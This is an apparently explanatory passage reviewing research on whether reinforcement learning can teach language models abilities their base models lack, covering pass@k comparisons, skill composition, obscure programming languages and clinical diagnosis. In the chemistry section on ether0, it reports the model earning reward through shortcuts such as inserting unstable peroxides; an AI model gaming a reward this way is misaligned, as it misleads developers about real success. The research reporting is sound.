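Every model lost more problems than it gained, but both numbers were small compared with the number it kept. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a problem has a success rate of 1 in 8,192 under both models, there is a 23% chance that only the base model solves it in 8,192 attempts, and the same chance that only the trained model does. Chance should therefore produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. It could easily explain the Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's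 36 gains and 163 losses.

Wu and colleagues also found independent evidence that the losses were real. They measured how well ProRL and its base model predicted reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the same problems. ProRL predicted this reasoning less well than its base model did on problems it no longer solved, and better on problems it newly solved.

The base model might still be able to solve a gained problem. After 8,192 failures, one can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. This study and the one by Yue and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability at each position. A solution that needs a rarer token would never appear, however many attempts the model got, even though softmax gives that token some probability.

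### ProRL and longer training

Most of the runs in these comparisons were short. According to Wen and colleagues, the team behind ProRL objects that earlier studies often trained on a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. ProRL is NVIDIA's method for prolonged reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a mixture of subjects. The method includes several measures against narrowing, including a KL penalty whose reference copy of the model is replaced periodically. Its developers claim that on some tasks the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets, while the trained model always succeeds.

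Four of ProRL's authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested ProRL on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Wu and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the ProRL team had described as hard for the base model. These are five of the 15 tasks for which they give full results:

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base | ProRL |
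|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Evaluating powers of numbers | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

The base model had some success on all 15 tasks. It appeared unable to solve the dice problems with four or fewer attempts, but solved every one within 8,192. Answer format may partly explain the different findings. The base model often gave answers in a form that the checker did not accept, such as a fraction in typesetting code, while ProRL had learned the expected form by training on Reasoning Gym problems. Learning the right format is a much smaller change than learning to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions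 and made the checker accept equivalent forms.

These results show that the base model does not fail completely on these tasks, but some individual problems still support a weaker form of ProRL's claim. The base model failed all 4,096 attempts on about 10% of the 20-point graphs, which suggests a success rate below about 1 in 1,400 on each. The ProRL model solved every graph within eight attempts. On the standard version of graph colouring, the base model already succeeded on 14% of first attempts, so training could find successes there and the skill could carry over to harder graphs. The formula for ideal training leaves out this generalization across problems.

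However, longer training did not prevent losses. ProRL barely improved with extra attempts on the leg-counting task and stopped improving after eight attempts on the powers task, and its base model overtook it on both. Wu and colleagues also followed another 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. These runs give no sign that more of the same training would eventually reverse the losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing training problems by difficulty can help where ordinary training does not.

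### What results from frontier models can show

The most capable models now solve problems far harder than any in these studies. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

If a problem was truly open, the model could not have memorized a published solution. The result is therefore good evidence that the finished system can produce new mathematics, but it does not show which stage of training made that possible. Before reinforcement learning, the model might have solved the same two problems once in 10,000 attempts, or it might have had no practical chance. In the first case, reinforcement learning made a rare success common enough to appear within the budget. In the second, training must have built the ability from successes on other problems.

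To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and many more attempts. Even that might not be conclusive. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in a million takes about three million attempts, all of them failures, which would be very expensive for long mathematical arguments.

Developers have published comparisons of this kind for smaller models. According to Yue and colleagues, DeepSeek saw a pattern similar to theirs on two benchmarks with an early mathematics model. By contrast, Wen and colleagues recount that NVIDIA's AceReason team reported higher pass@k after training, at values of k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. When Wu and colleagues gave the seven-billion-parameter AceReason model 2,048 attempts per problem on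 that benchmark, it solved 63.4% of the problems, while its base model solved 64.1%. The advantage may disappear with more attempts, or the two tests may have differed in other ways.

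## Can reinforcement learning combine known skills into a new one?

A solution can be "already in the base model" in two senses. The model may occasionally write the whole solution, or it may be able to carry out every step but never combine them. Suppose a model can work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and can add 340 to 68, but never splits 24 into 20 and 4 when asked for 17 × 24. It can do every calculation in this solution but has zero coverage of it, because coverage depends on complete responses.

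The pass@k comparisons behind the amplification view also count only complete solutions, so they show little about what reinforcement learning could build by combining a model's existing skills. To study that, researchers need to know exactly which skills the model has, which is easiest if they teach it artificial ones.

### Learning to nest string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, so "hello" becomes "helo", and func_15 puts brackets around every character. The names are meaningless, so the model could not have learned from pretraining what the functions do.

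The first stage of training covered single functions. The researchers showed the model each function's definition, sampled ten responses per problem and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it learned to predict the output from the function's name alone.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions, such as func_15(func_16("hello")). The model had to apply the inner function first, which gives "helo", and then bracket each letter. In the opposite order, the brackets would separate the two l's and both would stay. The reward was 1 for the right final string and 0 otherwise, and the model saw no definitions or worked solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on pairs from one set of functions and tested it on nested functions from another.

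They compared this with reinforcement learning on single functions only, and with rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples responses to the nested pairs and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
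| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If it could also chain them, it should have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the pairs and 0.9³ = 73% of the triples. It scored much lower, so it also had trouble combining the functions.

Training on pairs of functions also improved accuracy on longer chains, which the model had never practised. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. On five functions, the trained model was 4 percentage points ahead of the base model with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern on mathematics benchmarks, where the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew.

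The model also made different kinds of mistakes after training on pairs. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify its responses to the three-function problems. Before the training, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, and over a third misread its structure. Afterwards, none ignored it, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

Part of the new skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, but none on Countdown, it solved 35%. It solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers, though the other models solved almost none. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

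Reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning both trained the model on its own successful responses, but reinforcement learning also made failed responses less likely, which may account for some of its advantage. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would have learned from a teacher's worked solutions to nested problems.

The coverage condition still held in this experiment. The base model could solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, and the training program discarded any problem on which all 16 rollouts failed. The model therefore learned to combine functions by training on problems it sometimes solved, and then applied this skill to longer chains.

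### Practising skills separately

Reinforcement learning on separate skills usually improves those skills much more than the ability to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training problems that never rewarded the models for combining skills.

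He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained copies of the same model either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The difference was largest on tasks where the model had to work through several branches and then merge the results. All the models performed single operations almost perfectly, but the performance of the one trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the tasks grew longer.

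The structure of a combination, as well as its length, affects how hard it is to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models learning Countdown mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. The models remained weak at expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary problems with checkable answers. It joins two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. A model with 4 billion weights solved 40% of chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on the original problems, and 69% after training on the pairs. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58% and 78%. The models trained without pairs already solved many of the chains, so this is evidence that reinforcement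 learning can make models more reliable at combining skills, but it doesn't show that it can teach them to do so from nothing.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where reinforcement learning could not combine known skills. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They fine-tuned the model on separate problems of both kinds, then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, and it did not improve at all. When the fine-tuning data also included chains of two problems, the same reinforcement learning produced large gains.

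Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the string-function result. The two results are easier to reconcile given the chain lengths on which reinforcement learning started. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model sometimes completed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three, and their model, which had never seen a chain, may have completed almost none of them.

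### Models that know both operations

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) measured both the separate skills and the complete solutions before reinforcement learning. The task used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 58213, F gives 82135, and G then gives 12135, because 8 + 3 = 11. Each test problem chained two to four operations and included both F and G. An attempt earned the reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer were right.

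Qu prepared six versions of each of three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some versions learned only F by supervised fine-tuning, and others learned F and G separately. Some then received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed chains. Every version went through the same 150 GRPO updates in each of three runs with different random seeds. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 150 new chains before and after reinforcement learning.

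| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 chains | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

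In the fourth row, all three models carried out F and G almost perfectly when tested separately, but none solved a single test chain in 64 attempts per problem. The two Qwen models gained nothing from reinforcement learning. With 100 worked chains, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.4% of attempts before reinforcement learning, and the same reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%.

Gemma went from 0% to 47.6% without any worked chains, an apparent exception to the rule, but it had already solved a few training problems before reinforcement learning began. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six once, its success rate was six in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. A model with that success rate would have about a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so the 0%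 test score was not good evidence that Gemma could not solve them.

The explanation is plausible, but Qu arrived at it only after seeing the result. The Qwen models also failed all 9,600 test attempts, which does not rule out a success rate like Gemma's. A stronger test would first count all three models' successes on the training problems and then predict which models will learn.

The second and fifth rows show that separate skills are still useful. A hundred worked chains gave reinforcement learning a starting point in every model that had learned both F and G, but in none that had learned only F. In the third row, however, models that had never practised G alone used it correctly inside some complete solutions after 300 chains, yet failed almost every time when Qu asked for G by itself. A model can therefore fail a separate test of a skill that it can use in the right context.

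### Three starting states and the hand-over test

Qu proposes placing a model in one of three states for a given task, using two measurements. The first is how often the model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do and given the right input. The weakest step sets the second score, so a model that performs three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 20% of the time scores 20%.

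If both measurements are high, the model is in the amplification state, and reinforcement learning can make its existing solutions more frequent. If the model can do the steps but hardly ever completes a solution, it is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning can then work only if it finds a few complete solutions to reward, as it did with Gemma. If the model also lacks some of the steps, it is acquisition-limited and probably needs further supervised training first. The boundaries between these states depend on the training budget, and Qu offers no rule for setting them.

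A model might also, as happened with G, solve a task while failing the tests of its supposed steps. Qu treats this as a reason to check the measurement. The model may be using a different method or a memorized answer, or the test may present the step in an unfamiliar way.

To test whether a model struggles to assemble a solution, Qu suggests giving it the first t steps of a verified solution and measuring how often it finishes correctly. This rate is H(t), so H(0) is the ordinary success rate, and the difference H(t) − H(0) is the composition gap. For the chain F, G, F on 58213, one could supply 82135 as the result of the first step and ask the model to continue.

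A model that succeeds much more often when given the first steps of a solution doesn't necessarily have a problem with composition, because it has fewer steps left to get right. A model that gets each step right half the time almost never completes a ten-step calculation, but if given the first nine steps, it finishes 50% of the time. It is more useful to compare the model's success rate on the whole problem with the rate predicted from its accuracy on each step. A model that performs every step with 95% accuracy should complete ten of them about 60% of the time. If it almost never does, it probably has trouble choosing or connecting the steps. Qu also suggests comparing different kinds of help, such as naming the next operation or supplying only the current intermediate result. Qu reports no results from these tests.

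### Planning and execution in mathematics

For real mathematics problems, a strong model can extract a list of steps from a reference solution. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used such lists in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* to separate planning (choosing the right steps) from execution (carrying them out correctly). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on MATH problems. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each response included all the essential steps and, if so, whether it contained an error.

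Even the smallest model planned correct solutions to most MATH-500 problems, while execution depended heavily on model size. Reinforcement learning mainly improved execution. It reduced elementary mistakes and basic logic errors, but not mistakes about high-school-level facts. It also made accuracy much less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

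The 1.5-billion-weight model gained most on problems it already solved some of the time. Its success rate rose by up to 45 percentage points on training problems where it started at about 40%. On problems it had never solved, reinforcement learning produced two new successes in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall and blame it on weak planning. But their averages over the whole benchmark do not establish the cause, because a model can plan most problems well and still fail on the hardest ones, whether because of poor planning or something else.

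This is consistent with the string-function experiment, where reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model combined steps, because an algorithm that compares rollouts reinforces whatever separates the successful ones from the failures. Most attempts at MATH problems already had a sound plan, so success usually depended on avoiding slips. With nested functions, the model ignored the nesting in most attempts and had to notice it to succeed.

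Qin and colleagues also built a navigation task in which a small model had to work out a sequence of actions and apply it. Reinforcement learning did help the model solve more problems on this task, especially after the researchers removed misleading clues, reduced the number of possible actions or supplied four times as many training problems. They caution that new solutions are easier to find by brute force in such a small task.

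### Whether composition refutes the amplification view

These experiments count against the amplification view if it means that training cannot take a model beyond the problems its base model solves in a feasible number of attempts. The growing advantage on five nested functions is hard to explain if training only changes how often the model produces complete solutions it already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. In a smaller model whose pretraining data they controlled, reinforcement learning first made single steps more reliable and then merged several of them into valid shortcuts.

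Someone who thinks reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model can already do could apply that claim to the parts of a solution. They could say that the base model sometimes passed the output of one function to the next, and that reinforcement learning made this habit more common until it worked on longer chains. This explanation fits the string experiment well. It also fits the failure in *Select and Improve*, where a model taught only to work backwards from a result did not learn to work forwards through reinforcement learning, and stayed at about 12% on problems better suited to that method.

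But the restated claim predicts much less. Every response consists of tokens that the base model already writes, so if the parts can be arbitrarily small, no result could contradict the claim. It is testable only if its defenders name the parts before training and say which combinations the model should still be unable to produce afterward. The restated claim also no longer implies a practical limit on what training can achieve, since a model that learns to join two steps may go on to solve problems that need five.

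The coverage condition still applies in a more specific form. The base model needs the component skills and must occasionally combine them on some of the training problems, but it does not have to solve the hardest problems at the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found something similar when their models transferred long calculations to a context they had seen only in short problems.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion weights and from tasks with a handful of exact operations. Pretraining may expose a larger model to so many combinations that its initial success rate is rarely zero. Harder tasks may require choosing among thousands of possible steps that nobody has listed, which would make a first successful combination much harder to find by chance than a chain of F and G.

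## Why might a field of work have no successful attempts to learn from?

Mathematics may be an unusually easy subject for reinforcement learning, because pretraining text contains so many line-by-line solutions. In many other fields, people mostly publish results. A case report may give the final diagnosis without every possibility the doctor ruled out, and a signed contract leaves out the earlier offers. Skilled workers also keep many of their records private and never write down much of what they do. If models learn to complete tasks largely by imitating complete examples, they should rarely succeed where such examples are missing, and when every attempt fails, a success-or-failure reward gives them nothing to learn from.

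This argument is mostly inferred from the experiments on mathematics. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a narrower version of it for models that interpret images. They argue that in specialized work such as medical image diagnosis, the chance of a valid answer can be so small that every rollout in a group fails and the advantages vanish. They take this tiny success rate as a premise and attribute it to the model's limited knowledge of the field.

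A model may still solve some problems when the text it learned from leaves out steps. Mathematical writing also omits a lot. Gandhi and colleagues found little checking or backtracking on mathematical web pages, yet Qwen did both before reinforcement learning. In the experiment with zoo and school problems, very simple examples making up 1% of the pretraining text were enough for reinforcement learning to work on much longer problems.

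Long tasks are difficult for a separate reason, which is that small failure rates multiply. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 0.9^50 = 0.5% of the time. That is low, but it is not zero coverage. Qwen3-1.7B produced the film quotation about as rarely before training and still improved under the sparse reward. Slightly less accurate steps make a much bigger difference:

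| Accuracy on each step | Success on all 50 steps | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 70% | 1 in 56 million | 1 in 7 million |

The calculation assumes that mistakes cannot be repaired, which is true of some work. Where they can be, a model that makes a mistake on 10% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes is effectively 95% accurate per step, which raises its success rate from 0.5% to 7.7%.

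### Four obstacles in one chemistry project

Reinforcement learning can fail in a new field for reasons other than coverage. The research organization FutureHouse faced four obstacles when it built ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion weights. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues trained it on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions written as text (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025).

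**The model never samples a success.** This is the coverage problem. In one study, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks.

**No program can reliably check the answer.** A model might design a molecule with the right scent, but programs can't reliably predict scent from structure. For properties like this, Narayanan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions based on laboratory measurements. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so this format also produces some successes. But choosing a molecule from a list is a different task from designing one.

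**The model has no way to test its attempts.** Retrosynthesis is the task of finding a reaction that makes a given molecule from ingredients a chemist can buy. No laboratory could run hundreds of thousands of proposed reactions during training, so a separate neural network predicted what each would produce. This let the model practise, but the predictions can be wrong.

**The model can earn the reward through a shortcut.** Some early plausibility checks let the model reach a required number of oxygen atoms by inserting peroxides, which are often unstable. It could also make molecules more soluble by adding hydrazines, which are reactive nitrogen compounds. The researchers then required every ring and small cluster of atoms to appear in a molecule from their source data. This rule blocks many shortcuts, but it also rejects any valid design with a ring that isn't in the data.

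A shortcut produces plenty of reward, so a developer can mistake it for success. Zero coverage keeps the reward at zero, but so can a faulty checker or simulator. The developer can rule out some faults by submitting a known correct solution. If the checker accepts it, an expert can read a sample of the model's failures to see whether any were correct, and a sample of its rewarded answers to look for shortcuts.

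### Whether ether0's base model ever succeeded

In an early experiment, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on retrosynthesis without supervised fine-tuning first. They report that the model went from "zero success" to correct answers, which seems to contradict the coverage condition.

However, they do not report sampling the model many times before training, and a very low success rate would look like zero on a graph of accuracy. Their later retrosynthesis run used 96 groups of four rollouts at each of 1,264 steps, or about 485,000 rollouts. If the early run was of similar size, a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced nearly 50 successes even if the model had not improved. The main training runs also gave no reward for a correct answer in the wrong format. If the early run used the same rule, part of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

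To train ether0, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, on 14,021 examples of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and the Mistral model shortened. They kept examples with wrong answers because R1 was so rarely right and they wanted to familiarize the model with chemical reasoning and notation. After fine-tuning, accuracy was often still very low, but reinforcement learning improved it significantly on every task.

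At times, up to 90% of sampled groups gave no signal, so the researchers kept a store of problems that had recently produced both successes and failures, and drew part of each batch from it. When the task was predicting a reaction's product, more than 40% of groups were useful with the store, compared with about 20% without it. Ether0 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work in chemistry from a low success rate, but not that it can work from zero.

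### How to test for zero coverage

The most direct way to test whether the base model ever succeeds is to sample many attempts before training. If all n attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out successes during training requires testing about as many attempts as training will sample.

If the developer already has a correct solution, they can check coverage with less compute than sampling takes. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the solution's tokens, and the success rate is at least as high as the product. This can reveal success rates too low to find by sampling. A tiny product doesn't establish zero coverage, though, because the model may be more likely to produce a different correct solution or the same solution in different wording.

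Sampling can also miss successes because of how the developer runs the test. For example, Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that a higher temperature or a wider choice of tokens improved pass@k when k was large. A larger limitation is that a test with one prompt and one set of tools may be weak evidence of what the model can do with others.

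### Programming languages with little training text

Obscure programming languages separate the coverage problem from the other obstacles, because an interpreter can run the model's code and a set of tests can check the result. Brainfuck programs are written with eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid.

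*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), by the research group Improbable AI, tested models on tasks that included printing two letters, copying and sorting in the programming language Brainfuck. Most models stayed near 0% on copying and sorting, even when given the language's rules and some examples. OpenAI's o1, which had been through reinforcement learning, did better. The group concludes that models should learn to reason through reinforcement learning from the start, beginning with simplified tasks. Starting with simple tasks matters because an untrained model would almost never solve a hard one.

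*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), let models use files and an interpreter on the same problems in four of the languages. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. For comparison, Python has about 685,000 public code repositories on GitHub.

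| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Solved within 8 attempts, no tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 3.8% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 8.8% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 0% | 100% |

Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and without tools the models often included visible characters that the interpreter rejected. Scarce training text probably contributed to the low scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better in Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Whitespace. The designers of these languages also made them awkward on purpose.

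Eight attempts per problem are too few to show that the small gain from extra attempts is a sign of "a real capability ceiling", as Sharma and Chopra claim. The 640 failures in Whitespace are stronger evidence when pooled, because they imply an average success rate below about 0.5%. But that figure applies only to the conditions of the test. At a lower temperature, the same model solved two of the Shakespeare problems with one attempt at each.

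With tools, GPT-5.4 often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved fell from 79 to 29, which was still far more than it solved without tools.

The amount of practice mattered too. In the first study, every model scored 0% in Whitespace, even with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter. In the second, the model could run code without limit, submit three answers per problem and reuse its own helper programs across all 80 problems. Weaker models benefited much less on the hardest languages. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems, and more runs of the interpreter did not help it.

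### A task, a prompt and a budget

A model's success rate on a task depends on the prompt, tools and length limit it is given. Coverage depends on that rate and on how many attempts the training budget allows. GPT-5.4 had no observed successes in Whitespace under one set of conditions and solved every problem under another. A developer who wanted to improve it further at Whitespace could start reinforcement learning under the second set, where there are successes to reward.

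For the same reason, coverage applies to particular tasks rather than to a whole profession. Chemistry includes multiple-choice questions that a model can guess and syntheses that it may never get right. In medicine, a high exam score is weak evidence that a model would ever get through a week on a hospital ward successfully. Conversely, a model that fails at a long job may succeed at parts of it often enough to train on those parts.

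### Whether success carries over between fields

A developer might try to make up for low coverage in one field by training the model in another. This could work if the two fields use the same skills. For example, training on short calculations can help with long ones.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Within the fields they had trained on, individual models' changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30, and eight models got worse.

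The researchers then trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. Training on mathematics also helped with programming, but training on either subject lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, which covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have too little in common for training on some to help with others. The scores may also partly reflect answer format. One finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The correct answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score far higher, and the checker probably could not read many of the model's answers.

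Cheng and colleagues tested whether training in one field improves scores in others, using Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from six fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from other fields. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables did not rise much unless the training problems came from the same field.

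The researchers suggest that the first three fields benefited more because pretraining text covers them better, but they did not measure how much of that text came from each field. Difficulty could also explain the difference, since the easier benchmarks within mathematics and programming gained much more from training in other fields than the harder ones did.

The study is also evidence that little pretraining text doesn't always mean zero coverage. All the rewards in Guru were 1 or 0, so practice on logic puzzles could only work if the models solved some of them during training. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out an arrangement from a list of clues, both sizes of Guru's final model outperformed their base models when given many attempts. But Cheng and colleagues had removed every problem that a stronger model failed in all 16 attempts, because they suspected errors in the data.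 Their results are therefore weak evidence about the problems where coverage was most likely to be missing.

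## Can reinforcement learning teach clinical diagnosis?

Diagnosing a patient takes more than naming a disease from a complete written case. In an examination question, someone has already selected the relevant symptoms and test results, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Textbooks and examinations give a language model many examples of the written task. If a base model rarely succeeds at tasks that are missing from its training data, it should have more trouble gathering the information than naming the disease.

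### The gap between a written case and a patient

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, on CRAFT-MD, a benchmark of 1,273 cases. The model either read the full case or questioned a simulated patient, and then either picked a diagnosis from a list or wrote its own.

| Information | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
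| Complete written case | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| Model takes the history itself | 82.4% | 58.1% |

The model's accuracy fell from 94.2% on the easiest version to 58.1% on the one closest to clinical practice, but part of that drop comes from removing the answer options. When the model had to write its own diagnosis, its accuracy was 23.2 percentage points lower if it also had to take the history. With multiple choice, the difference was 11.8 points, perhaps because a list of options helps the model recognize a disease from an incomplete history.

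A success rate of 58.1% is far from zero coverage. If every case had this rate, almost 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. But 58.1% is an average, so there could still be some cases that the model never solves.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, examined 222 cases handled by MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and found errors in 155. The model ordered tests that had little to do with the diseases it was considering. It kept a diagnosis despite contrary results, or switched between unrelated ones. In longer investigations, it also lost track of which tests it had already ordered.

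### Practising on simulated patients

Liévin and colleagues tried to improve the investigation by having the model practise on patients played by another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one case, a 33-year-old woman reports swollen lips. The cause is lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug she started two weeks earlier, but she names it only if the model asks exactly which blood-pressure medicine she takes.

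The researchers generated about 57,000 cases and applied GRPO to Gemini 3.5 Flash without first fine-tuning it on example consultations. But the model was a released product, so its starting success rate already reflected Google's earlier training.

The reward is dense. Language-model graders score 26 aspects of each consultation from 1 to 5, and the training program combines the scores into one reward. The treatment plan counts for a third of the total and the diagnosis for two-ninths. History-taking, communication, written notes and conversational style count for one-ninth each. Dangerous mistakes and very long conversations lose points. Attempts that all end in the wrong diagnosis can therefore still earn different rewards, which gives GRPO a signal to learn from.

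After training, free-text accuracy on CRAFT-MD rose from 58.1% to 62.8% when the model took the history itself. Liévin and colleagues state that none of the individual CRAFT-MD comparisons reached statistical significance, although the two confidence intervals for this one barely overlap. Better history-taking may explain only a small part of the gain, because free-text accuracy also rose, from 81.3% to 84.5%, on complete written cases, where the model asks nothing. The gap between the two settings therefore shrank only from 23.2 to 21.7 points.

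Other tests show a clearer change in how the model investigates. On AgentClinic cases derived from hospital records, the trained model's conversations averaged 15.8 turns, up from 11.2 before training. Its diagnostic accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, but this increase was again not significant (p = 0.079). In a blinded comparison of the two models on 97 simulated consultations, clinicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%.

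The automatic scores also show a larger improvement in information gathering than in diagnosis. Reinforcement learning raised the share of ordinary cases on which the model earned at least 4 out of 5 for diagnosis from 86.4% to 88.4%. It raised the model's average score for asking about the patient's work, habits and home life from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5. The same automatic grading supplied the training reward, so the clinicians' judgements are better evidence.

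### Results for tests that no doctor ordered

The simulated patients in ResidencyRL answer questions, but the model never sees the results of the tests it recommends. Hospital records contain results, but only for the tests that doctors performed, so if a model orders a different scan, its result won't be in the record.

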